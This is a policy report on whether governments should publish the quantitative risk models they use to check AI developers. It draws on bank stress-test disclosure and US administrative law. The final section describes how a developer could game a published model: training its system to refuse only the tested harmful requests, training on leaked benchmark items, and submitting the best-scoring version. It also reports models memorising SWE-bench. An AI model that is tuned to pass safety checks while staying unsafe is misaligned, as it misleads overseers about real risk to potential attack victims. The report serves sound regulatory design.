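# Whether governments should publish the risk models they use to check AI developers

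## What a government risk model for AI contains and what could be published

A quantitative risk model of AI is a calculation that turns evidence about an AI system into an estimate of the harm it could lead to over some period, usually a year. The companies that build the most capable AI models ("developers") already judge such risks before a release, though mostly in words. A government body could check their judgements by building and maintaining its own quantitative model, called a reference model, and running it on every developer's system.

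Whoever keeps a reference model has to decide how much of it to publish. Publication makes the model contestable, because those affected and outsiders can check it and get its errors corrected. It also makes gaming easier. Gaming means improving the score that a model or test gives without a matching fall in the real risk. The worry about gaming rests on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people earn rewards for moving it. For example, exam results become a worse measure of what pupils know once schools start drilling for the exam.

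Bank supervisors have dealt for longer than anyone in AI with the question of whether to publish their risk models. In a stress test, a regulator calculates how much capital a bank would lose in a hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has decided to publish its full stress-test models, so others can learn from banking's experience. AI has no comparable record yet, and its risk calculations are much newer.

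### From a scenario to a number

An AI risk model starts from a hypothetical scenario that specifies who attacks, what they attack and how. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine cyberattack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each scenario, it estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Multiplying these four estimates gives the expected yearly loss.

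"Expected" has its statistical sense here. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1 billion counts as an expected loss of $100 million, even though the actual loss will be either $1 billion or nothing. Recent proposals for regulation also measure risk this way. *CENTRY* (2026), for instance, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour and gives each component of the system a "risk budget", a limit on how much it may add to the total.

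Estimating an attack's chance of success takes the most work. Murray and colleagues broke each attack into steps, using a public catalogue of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK, and assigned each step a probability of success given that the previous step had worked. An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so the probabilities multiply. Five steps with a 0.6 chance each give the whole attack a chance of about 0.08. If AI help raises one step to 0.9, the attack's chance rises by half, to about 0.12. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a step, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Two routes at 0.3 each give 0.51, so a modeller who forgets the second route will underestimate the risk.

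To estimate probabilities for a world without AI assistance, Murray and colleagues used incident data from police, government agencies and security firms. These data are patchy because attackers say little about their failures and victims often hide what happened. To estimate how AI would change the probabilities, they used evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold. They chose two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Success on these tasks doesn't show how much an AI would help someone break into a real company, so the team needed expert judgement. Nine of the 43 security experts they approached estimated how each factor in one ransomware scenario would change if attackers had an AI able to solve tasks of a given difficulty. The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses, discussed their differences and then estimated again. A computer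 drew repeatedly from the ranges to produce a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate various experts. On the scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. A regulator's choice of whom to ask may therefore affect the risk estimate more than anything the developer does. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them so that experts could find exactly where they disagree.

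### A published model with a pass mark

A reference model also needs a pass mark, which can be a level of estimated risk or a test score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out a cyber risk model with both kinds of pass mark. For each type of attack, the risk model multiplies the number of attempts per year, the probability of success and the harm per success. It does this once with AI assistance and once without it, takes the difference, and adds up the differences across all attack types. It then multiplies the sum by a factor for how the developer releases the AI model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the AI model through a public interface, and lower if only vetted customers can. It can be above 1 if the weights are downloadable, since users can then copy the AI model and remove its protections.

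The evidence on capability comes from a simulated corporate network that an AI agent has to take over in 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. Anterola and colleagues left out the Cybench benchmark because leading AI models already solved about 93% of it. Murray and colleagues had published a risk model that relies on Cybench only seven months earlier, which suggests that a reference model would need frequent updates.

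The central estimate is that a system as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if it were open to the public. For comparison, the damage figure in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI, is $1 billion. To bring the estimate below $1 billion, safeguards and access rules would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

The authors rightly call all of these values illustrative. They scale everything to an estimate of $500 billion for the world's yearly cybercrime losses, which could as easily be $100 billion or $1 trillion. About 73% of the headline figure comes from phishing and other low-skill crime. Defenders also use AI against these crimes, but the model doesn't account for that. The factors for the different forms of release are the authors' guesses. California's $1 billion refers to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion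 is a year's total over a great many small ones.

The conclusion that public access exceeds the threshold is much more reliable than the exact estimate of harm. Even with the lowest figure for cybercrime losses, the estimate for public access is about $13.6 billion, far over the threshold, though this still depends on guesses about how much AI adds to attacks. The result for vetted access is less certain. It is below the threshold at the central estimate but within a factor of two of it near the top of the range, so whether a firm that releases its model this way passes could depend on a number nobody has measured.

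The second pass mark in the paper is a test score rather than a dollar amount. A developer must strengthen its protections once its model, with a fixed computing budget, completes the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. The lower end of a confidence interval must be above zero, a condition meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule. With the type of interval specified, however, a single successful run is enough to meet that condition and trigger the rule.

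For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues set up the same kind of calculation but did not complete it because they found the evidence too thin to support a number. A regulator might have to conclude the same, so a reference model that covers cyberattacks well could lack an estimate for biological weapons, the risk that worries many people most.

### A small model with round numbers

The closest published example of such a risk model is the "uplift model" in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), co-written by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. It multiplies the number of misuse attempts per year by the average chance of success and the damage per success. It does this calculation with and without the AI assistant, then compares the difference with a threshold. The model treats safeguards,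 which are measures to stop the assistant from giving harmful help, such as refusals, filters and account checks, as a source of delay. Testers record how many hours they need to get each harmful request answered, and the model calculates how much that delay lowers the chance that an amateur with limited patience will succeed.

A simpler version treats each attempt as either blocked or not:

yearly expected harm = attempts × share that get past safeguards × added chance of success × damage

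The "added" chance is the increase over the attacker's chance of success without the AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 people a year try to misuse a system for one kind of attack and one in ten gets past the safeguards. The system's help raises their chance of success by half a percentage point, and a successful attack does $1 billion of damage. The 20 attempts that get through would produce an average of 0.1 extra successes a year, or one every ten years, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If the regulator's limit is $50 million, the developer fails, because the expected harm is twice the limit. To pass, it would have to halve one of the four factors or reduce several by less.

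### Running the model beside the developer's own

A developer would send the regulator its own estimate and the evidence for it. The regulator would then run the reference model on the same system and compare the results. Suppose the developer reports that 4% of attempts get past its safeguards, which gives an estimate of $40 million and a pass, but the regulator's testers find 10%, which gives $100 million. If the two sides agree on everything else, the whole gap comes from that one measurement, and both know what to argue about. A verbal rating such as "moderate risk" would have hidden the disagreement.

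The check's independence depends on who supplies the inputs. The number of attempts and the damage are facts about the world rather than any one company, so a regulator can set them once for all developers. Someone has to measure the other two factors for each system. A regulator that copies the developer's figures for these will catch arithmetic mistakes and odd assumptions about attackers, but it needs testers with access to the system to find weak safeguards. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would have to see, including how often banned users get back in with false identities, how often people evade monitoring, and how well the company guards the model's weights.

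The regulator also has to decide what happens after a bad result. It could block the release or only require the developer to explain the difference. Anterola and colleagues prefer something close to the second option. They would use the result to trigger closer scrutiny and leave the decision on release to a fuller review. Harsher consequences increase what a developer gains from a better score, so Goodhart's law applies more strongly.

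### The position in December 2026

No government appears to run a reference model for AI, but governments do judge AI models, and in the United States these judgements have already affected releases. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary government review before release. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. OpenAI still restricted the first release of its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. In August five Democratic senators attacked the "opaque standards" behind such decisions, according to Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office (*Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In their *Senate AI Model Access Letter*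 (2026), they asked which agencies and officials evaluate the risk, so for now the alternative to a published model is official judgement by a method that senators can't see.

Six large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump at the end of September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own controls without estimating how much harm its model might do.

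Three bills in Congress go further, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says they share a design with a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a regime of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to safety standards set by the government. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would both leave testing to independent verification organisations. A regulator with the powers in the SAFE draft could plausibly build a reference model, but the bills, as the paper describes them, centre on tests and approvals rather than a calculation of expected harm.

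The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes close to requiring such a calculation but doesn't supply one. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explained the Act's benchmark as risk mitigation good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying that test requires some estimate of both the benefits and the risk.

In Europe, the EU AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The code of practice that accompanies the act asks developers to model and estimate systemic risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that these estimates can be quantitative or qualitative, and can be given as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate form. The code therefore provides for the developer's half of the comparison, but different developers' estimates may not be comparable with one another. The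 UK AI Security Institute tests leading models itself, including on the 32-step network attack, and its staff helped to write the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues. It has many of the parts of a government risk model, but there is no public sign that it has combined them into a standing model with a pass mark.

The slow progress has technical causes as well as political ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, reports that the AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for risk assessments but leave the method largely open. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint for a US federal framework and found that its severe-risk evaluations and audits depend on methods that do not exist yet. No authority enforces a common minimum standard either. Anterola and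 colleagues observe that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for missing a shared standard.

### The parts that could be disclosed

A regulator deciding whether to publish its reference model has at least six choices to make, because it can release the model's parts separately.

| Part | What it contains | In the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and equations | The factors and the way they combine | Four factors, multiplied |
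| Parameter values | The number for each factor, with its source and range | 200; 0.10; 0.005; $1 billion |
| Scenarios | The attacker, the target and the method | One kind of attack by people misusing the system |
| Evaluation tasks | The actual requests and exercises that testers use | The harmful requests behind the figure of 0.10 |
| Pass marks | The limit that decides the outcome | $50 million |
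| Results for each developer | The estimate and the verdict, by company | $100 million, a fail |

Publishing only the structure of a risk model, and keeping everything else secret, still allows some kinds of checking. For example, in the paper by Clymer and colleagues, the formula for risk in a world without the AI assistant contains the success rate of attackers who have the assistant with no safeguards. Taken literally, the formula would mean that a safeguarded assistant never adds to the risk. This is evidently a slip, since the paper defines the correct term a few lines earlier. Any careful reader can find it there, but the same slip in a secret government model could survive for years.

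People with no opinion on the model's equation may still dispute its parameter values. A criminologist, for example, might have a strong view on whether 200 attempts a year is plausible. Some values also reveal information about a particular company, such as the share of attempts that its safeguards let through, so a regulator might publish only the values common to all companies.

Publishing evaluation tasks reveals more about a test than publishing the scenario behind them. Developers who read a scenario might learn that the regulator worries about ransomware attacks on small firms. If they also saw the tasks, they would know which requests the testers will type. Test designers often keep some items secret, as held-out tests, so that no one can prepare for them specifically. A regulator could do the same and still describe the scenario in full.

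Some results for individual developers are already public. The UK AI Security Institute's findings on Mythos Preview appeared under the model's name, and OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's score on the network attack in its safety documentation. Congress has considered making official assessments more secret. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have exempted assessment reports and their supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

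Publishing some of these parts can reveal information about the others. Suppose the regulator publishes only the structure and the $50 million limit, and tells each developer its own result in private. A developer that knows 0.10 of attempts got past its safeguards, and receives a result of $100 million, can divide the result by 0.10 to find that the three secret factors multiply to $1 billion. Each percentage point off the share that gets through therefore lowers the result by $10 million, and the developer passes at 0.05. It now knows how its test score affects its verdict, although the regulator has published no parameter values.

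## Why a regulator would let others see and challenge its model

The fullest official account of what a regulator would gain by publishing its reference model comes from banking. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve Board proposed to disclose the 21 component models behind its stress test, including their equations, variables and coefficients, and to explain its modelling choices. It would publish this documentation every year, invite comments on any material change and answer the substantive comments before making the change.

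The Board expected four benefits: a more credible test, better feedback on the models, easier business planning for banks, and better-informed investors. It judged that these benefits justified the costs, though it quantified neither.

### Which benefits carry over to AI

One argument for publishing a risk model is that it makes the results more credible. If the model is secret, a supervisor could adjust a stress test until a bank got the result the supervisor wanted, and nobody outside would know. The Federal Reserve Board argued that people who can inspect the models will be more confident that neither supervisors nor banks have steered the results. Research gives this claim only mild support. The Board cites a 2016 review by Cucciniello and colleagues of work on government transparency, and describes the effect on trust as "mixed-to-positive".

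This benefit applies to AI almost unchanged. American officials already influence when AI models are released, using standards that five senators called opaque. If a regulator published its reference model and its results, outsiders could check whether two developers with the same test scores received the same verdict.

Feedback probably matters even more for AI than for banking. The Federal Reserve can estimate its models from records of past losses and revenues, whereas Anterola and colleagues had to guess several of their main factors. An insurer with better data on cybercrime losses could change their result fivefold. But finding enough qualified critics is difficult. The largest banks have to run their own stress tests, so they employ people who can scrutinize the official models. For AI, Murray and colleagues got estimates from only about a fifth of the security experts they approached.

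Critics can also come from inside the regulator. Miran (2025), a member of the Federal Reserve's Board, supported disclosure in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He also called the assumptions behind the Board's own 2026 scenario "largely implausible" and said he was curious to see how commenters would respond.

A bank that knows the models can plan ahead by calculating how a new line of lending would change the capital it must hold. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), a trade group for large banks, argued in a court complaint that banks otherwise hold extra capital, which it called "uncertainty buffers", in case the test produces a surprise. Before training a system, an AI developer could similarly work out how strong its safeguards must be for a public release, or whether it should plan to serve only vetted customers. In the small model described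 earlier, a developer would know in advance that it must block 95% of misuse attempts rather than 90%, which could lead it to invest in safeguards sooner. But the same calculation would show it the cheapest way to improve its score, so a regulator can't offer this benefit without some risk of gaming.

The benefit to investors is the weakest of the four for AI. The Federal Reserve cites studies in which banks' share prices, and the cost of insuring against their default, moved after stress-test announcements. Investors who react may discourage banks from taking risks. But these studies concern the test results, which the Federal Reserve already publishes each June, so they provide little evidence of what publishing the models would add. The Federal Reserve also notes that Kok and colleagues (2023) attribute the effect on banks' risk-taking more to supervisors' scrutiny than to disclosure.

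Shareholders lose money when a bank's loans go bad, but the harm that an AI reference model estimates would fall mainly on strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Investors in a developer might therefore ignore a bad result unless it could block a release or expose the company to lawsuits.

### The duty to disclose in US law

The Federal Reserve Board acknowledged as early as 2017 that disclosure had "significant public benefits", according to the Bank Policy Institute. It still kept the full models secret because it feared that banks would use them to change their results without changing their risks. Bowman (2025), the Board's vice chair for supervision, complained in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

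The legal pressure came from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make rules. To make a binding rule, an agency must publish a proposal, invite comments, consider them and explain the final rule, a process called notice and comment. The Act's text only requires the agency to announce the substance of its proposal or the issues involved, and doesn't mention its data or calculations.

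Judges added the requirement that agencies disclose the critical data behind their rules. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an agency should not make rules based on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. It applied the principle to a regulator's internal technical work in *American Radio Relay League v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008).

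That case concerned broadband internet delivered over power lines, which can interfere with radio. To check whether a system complied with its limits, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could measure the signal at one distance and calculate its strength at another. It assumed that the signal fell by 40 decibels, to a hundredth of its strength, for every tenfold increase in distance. The League, which represents amateur radio operators, submitted British studies that pointed to a fall of 20 decibels, to a tenth. At ten times the distance, the FCC's assumption therefore gave an interference estimate ten times weaker than the League's figure did. This single number could decide whether a system passed, much as a parameter in an AI reference model could.

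The FCC said it had relied partly on five studies by its own staff, but it released them only after making the rule, and with parts blacked out. The court ordered the FCC to disclose the studies in full and take comments on them. Citing an earlier case, it said an agency may not hide the technical information it uses. The court also told the FCC to justify the 40-decibel figure or choose another, but did not decide which figure was right.

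The League, which now calls itself ARRL, later described what the FCC had blacked out (ARRL, 2009). One study had found "no noticeable decay" in the signal 230 metres along the line. In another, the FCC had left in a company executive's argument that his system would have passed if distance had been measured differently, but had removed its own staff's verdict that the argument was "invalid". This is the winning side's account, though it quotes the documents. The second study shows how a partial release can mislead more than no release, because readers saw the company's defence without the staff's rejection of it.

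The duty covers only studies the agency relies on, and challengers must show that they had something useful to say about the missing material. One of the judges pointed out that an agency can keep a study out of the record by not relying on it. The doctrine may not last. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the Supreme Court in 2018, accepted the result in the radio case because of precedent but wrote that *Portland Cement* "stands on a shaky legal foundation". He argued that nothing in the Act's text requires such disclosure, and that the Supreme Court had told judges in 1978 not to invent extra procedures for agencies.

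### The banks' lawsuit

On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek comment on its stress-test models. The next day five bank and business groups, including the Bank Policy Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce, sued it because a deadline for challenging some of the underlying rules was approaching. They wanted the Federal Reserve to put its models and scenarios through notice and comment from 2026, but did not ask the court to abolish stress tests.

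Their main legal claim was that the models are themselves binding rules, because the results determine how much capital a bank must hold. They also argued that keeping the models secret violated a separate duty to publish rules and the constitutional right to fair notice. The Bank Policy Institute gave the example of losses from fraud, cyberattacks, legal trouble and similar events. These made up 22% of all projected losses in the 2024 test, yet banks could not learn how the Federal Reserve had estimated them or even see their own figures.

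In the complaint, the groups also responded to the argument that publication invites gaming. They said that adjusting to a published standard is simply compliance, and that banks can't quickly sell large portfolios and buy them back, and supervisors would notice if they tried. They also said that if a bank could improve its result without reducing its risk, the model would have a flaw, and the best way to find flaws is to let more experts look. This last reply is the strongest and also applies to AI, but it works only if the regulator repairs flaws faster than firms exploit them. The point about slow sales has no close parallel in AI, because a developer can change a filter or retrain a model much faster than a bank can sell its loans.

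No court has ruled on these arguments. In May 2025 the two sides asked the judge to pause the case, and the Federal Reserve agreed to disclose its models by 30 September, according to *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*. On 1 October they asked for a longer pause, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay in stress test lawsuit* (2025), and the Board considered its proposals later that month. It adopted a final rule in 2026. The lawsuit shows that the threat of a ruling can lead a regulator to disclose its model, but it sets no precedent that a future AI regulator would have to follow.

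### When these duties would reach an AI model

Whether a regulator would have to open an AI reference model to public comment would depend largely on what follows from a bad result. The closest precedents are two cases cited in the Bank Policy Institute's *Plaintiffs' Motion For Summary Judgment* (2025). In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), a steel company asked the Environmental Protection Agency to take its waste off a list of hazardous substances, and the agency refused because of what its model predicted about the waste. The agency called the model just one of many tools, but the D.C. Circuit found that the agency treated it as binding in most cases and so should have put it through notice and comment. In *Batterton v. Marshall* (1980), the same court reached a similar conclusion about a statistical method for measuring unemployment, because its figures were used in a formula for distributing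 federal grants. Both summaries come from the bank groups that filed the motion, and they chose the cases to support their side.

If Congress let an agency block AI models and the agency used a reference model with a fixed pass mark to decide, the case would be much like *McLouth*. The agency would probably have to publish the reference model and take comments before using it. If an agency used a reference model to justify a general rule, such as a minimum standard for safeguards, it would probably also have to publish the technical studies and data it relied on for comment, under the duty from *Portland Cement*.

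Guidance is different because the Act exempts general statements of policy from notice and comment. An agency could say that a result above the pass mark only leads to further questions, roughly as Anterola and colleagues recommend, and would then have a good argument that the reference model is not binding. That argument would weaken if every developer above the pass mark delayed its release, because the judges in *McLouth* looked at what the agency did as well as what it said.

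These duties are even less likely to apply to voluntary schemes. The government review created in June 2026 and the White House accord both depend on companies' agreement, so a reference model used in either would probably not count as a binding rule. Such schemes can still have large effects, as the restricted first release of GPT-5.6 showed. A secret model used in one could therefore have real influence, and outsiders would have few legal ways to see it.

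Security is the other large gap. The Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment, and freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold properly classified material. The radio case offers little guidance here, because the FCC never argued that releasing its studies would cause any other confidentiality problem. An AI regulator could argue that releasing the detailed steps of a biological attack would cause one. It would have much more trouble arguing this about the formula that combines attempts, success rates and damage, because researchers have already published several versions of it.

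Congress could also settle the matter by writing a duty to publish, or an exemption, into the law that creates the regulator. All of this applies only to US federal agencies. A British or European body would have to follow the law of its own jurisdiction.

### What Goldman Sachs's appeal corrected

The best-documented correction to a stress-test result came before the Federal Reserve opened its models. The test sets each large bank's "stress capital buffer", the capital it must hold above the minimum that applies to every bank. The Federal Reserve calculates the buffer by adding a year of planned dividends to the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test's hypothetical recession, and sets it at no less than 2.5%. The ratio is the bank's capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counted more heavily.

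In June 2024 the Federal Reserve told Goldman Sachs that its capital buffer would be 6.4%. The bank appealed, and reviewers who had not built the models examined its four arguments. The Federal Reserve's *Response to request for reconsideration* (2024) gives the outcome.

| Goldman Sachs's argument | Decision |
|---|---|
| Losses in value from selling businesses should not affect projected expenses | Upheld |
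| Write-downs on certain investments should not affect them either | Upheld |
| The revenue model reacts too strongly to recent results | Rejected |
| Total assets are a poor guide to future expenses | Rejected |

The two successful arguments concerned one-off costs. The stress test projects a bank's future expenses partly from its recent ones, so the loss Goldman Sachs took when it sold GreenSky, a lending platform, raised its projected expenses in the hypothetical recession. The Federal Reserve agreed that such costs would not recur, removed or adjusted them, and cut the buffer to 6.2%. In June, Goldman Sachs (2024) had announced a total capital requirement of 13.9%. After the decision, Goldman Sachs (2024) gave the figure as 13.7%, which is $2 less capital for every $1,000 of risk-weighted assets. According to The Spokesman-Review, this was the first time the Federal Reserve had approved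 such a request.

The Federal Reserve later cited the appeal as an example of the feedback that disclosure could encourage. But the appeal is mixed evidence for publication, because Goldman Sachs won without seeing the full models, using data about its own business that outsiders would have struggled to check. A private appeal may be enough to correct errors of this kind.

Secrecy may have mattered more for the two rejected arguments, which were about the models' design. The Federal Reserve replied that the models had worked as intended, which is a weak answer to a criticism of their design. It still told its staff to look for possible refinements to the parts that Goldman Sachs had criticised. It also promised to show each bank the projected path of its capital through all nine quarters of the test, and planned to collect better data on one-off costs. These changes could improve the test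 for every bank, so the appeal may have done more good than the change of 0.2 percentage points alone.

### Whether corrections run in one direction

Goldman Sachs had an obvious reason to look for errors that raised its requirement, and none to report errors that lowered it. If all firms behave this way, a model can become less accurate even though every correction is right. Suppose a reference model contains ten errors. Five overstate the yearly harm by $10 million each and five understate it by the same amount, so the total is accurate. If developers get the first five corrected and nobody reports the others, the estimate will be $50 million too low.

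Public comments on another bank rule fit this worry. In 2023 US regulators proposed new capital requirements for large banks under the international agreement Basel III, and this time they published their formulas. An economist cited in the banks' complaint estimated that the proposal would raise requirements by 16%, or about $180 billion. The law firm Latham & Watkins found that more than 97% of the 356 comments it counted opposed the proposal or raised substantial concerns about it. The Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, then told Congress to expect "broad and material changes".

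The Bank Policy Institute presents this episode as proof that comments improve rules, and points out that the critics included civil-rights advocates, academics and union executives as well as banks. The same numbers could also reflect industry pressure. They aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because a proposal that really was too strict would attract the same comments. The number of comments matters in practice, even though an agency has to answer arguments rather than count votes. Its staff will spend their time on the problems people raise, and firms can afford to raise more of them than anyone else.

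The usual reply is that academics and public-interest groups can contest the errors that favour industry. The radio case shows that this can happen. The League successfully challenged an assumption that made the new technology look less harmful, and it was not a regulated company trying to relax a rule. But its members understood radio and would personally suffer the interference, and it could pay for years of litigation. Many groups lack these advantages. Even so, the League saw the full studies only in 2009, more than four years after the FCC made the rule. AI agents went from barely starting the simulated network attack to completing it in about two years, so a correction that took four years would probably concern an obsolete model.

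The people with the most to lose if a model underestimates AI risk are the future victims of attacks, who don't yet know who they are. Hospitals, banks and insurers could act for some of them, since they pay for damage from cyberattacks and have data on it. Academic researchers can find errors that make the estimate too high or too low, but they have less reason than a developer to spend months on a government model. A regulator that wants balanced criticism may therefore have to pay for some of it, or have its own staff look for errors that make AI seem too safe.

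Keeping the model secret would not solve the problem. Goldman Sachs could appeal under the old system because the Federal Reserve sent it a result and the bank knew its own accounts. An academic who suspected that the test was too lenient had neither the equations nor a right of appeal. Under a secret AI reference model, developers could still learn about the model from their own results and argue with the regulator in private. The people best placed to find errors in the developers' favour would have nothing to examine.

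## How a developer could lower its score without lowering the risk

The banks that sued the Federal Reserve argued that adjusting to a published standard is simply compliance, which is often true. A developer that reads a published reference model, sees that weak safeguards are raising its score and fixes them has done what the regulator wanted. Adjusting becomes gaming when the score falls much further than the risk. The small model with round numbers shows how easily this could happen.

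### Fixing only what the tests cover

In that model, 20 of 200 misuse attempts a year get past the safeguards, which puts the expected harm at $100 million, twice the regulator's limit.

Now suppose the regulator publishes its tests, which cover 40% of attack types, and that attackers spread their attempts evenly, so 80 of the 200 attempts are of a covered type. The developer trains its system to refuse only the kinds of request in the tests. The share of attempts that get through falls from 0.10 to 0.01 for the covered types and stays at 0.10 for the others. The regulator measures 0.01, applies it to all 200 attempts and estimates the harm at $10 million, well under the limit. But an average of 0.8 attempts of the covered types and 12 of the others get through each year, so the true harm is $64 million, which is over the limit.

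An honest competitor halves its failure rate everywhere, to 0.05. Its measured and true harm are both $50 million, so it only just passes. In the official results, its system looks five times as dangerous as the one tuned to the tests, although it is safer.

Attackers will also switch to other types of attack if the covered ones stop working, and soon perhaps only 20% of attempts will be of a covered type. The tuned system's true harm then rises to $82 million, while its official score stays at $10 million. The honest developer's figures stay the same because its safeguards are equally strong against every type of attack.

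| | Measured harm | True harm | True harm after attackers shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Tuning to the published tests | $10 million | $64 million | $82 million |
| Halving all failures | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The tuning removes $36 million of real harm before attackers adapt, but it lowers the score by $90 million. Broader tests would narrow this gap. If the tests cover a share c of all attempts, the tuned system's true harm is $100 million − $90 million × c, which drops below the limit once c passes about 56%. With tests that broad, even a cynical developer would have to make its system acceptably safe, at least until attackers switched to types of attempt the tests leave out.

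The example also assumes that nothing the system learns about covered attacks carries over to the others. If enough carried over to cut the other failures from 0.10 to 0.05, the true harm would be $34 million and the developer would deserve its pass. Nobody can work out from the equation how much will carry over, but experiments with AI benchmarks give some idea.

### Training on published tasks or close copies

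Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a ranking that developers care about a great deal. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a developer could gain by training on conversations from the site. They trained three copies of a small language model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from the Arena. They compared each copy's answers with those of a fixed rival on 500 Arena questions, using another AI model as the judge.

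The copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on test-like data more than doubled the win rate without improving general knowledge as measured by MMLU. The training might still have helped with tasks that resemble the Arena's questions more closely than a multiple-choice exam does, and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. But the experiment used modest resources, and a large developer has more data and more reason to optimise for the test.

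The Arena was supposed to resist this kind of tuning because its users keep asking new questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions they received in December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month. A regulator that writes new test items every year might have the same problem if the new items resemble the old ones.

Coding benchmarks provide the best-documented case of tests leaking into training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from public projects. An AI model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests it can't see check the result. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and it became a standard measure across the industry. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it.

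OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they remembered of the benchmark. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem and could change its approach between turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview needed only a problem's ID to give the description and the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on. It gave examples of memorization but did not estimate how many points this added to the models' scores.

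Other measurements suggest that the effect is real but hard to measure. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites research in which models identified the location of the faulty file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench problems and up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark. The 53% shows how often a model can get the location right without having seen the benchmark. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports that the same research found models reproduce the official fixes far more often than comparable outside code.

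Leaked test tasks could raise or lower the risk that a model estimates for an AI system. Developers want high scores on coding benchmarks, but a high score on a hacking test such as Cybench raises the estimated risk. Training on leaked Cybench solutions would make a system look more dangerous than it is, so a developer has no reason to do it. A developer could, however, lower its estimated risk by training on the harmful requests that testers use to check safeguards. The system could learn to refuse those requests and close paraphrases of them while still answering others that are just as harmful. Publishing the tasks that measure safeguards therefore carries a greater risk of gaming than publishing the tasks that measure capability.

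### Choosing the version or set-up that scores best

A developer can raise its score without training on the test by testing many versions of a system and submitting only the best result, though some of that score will be luck. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies do this in private, and that Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. To measure the effect, they entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, but a company that can discard the lower score still benefits from it. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

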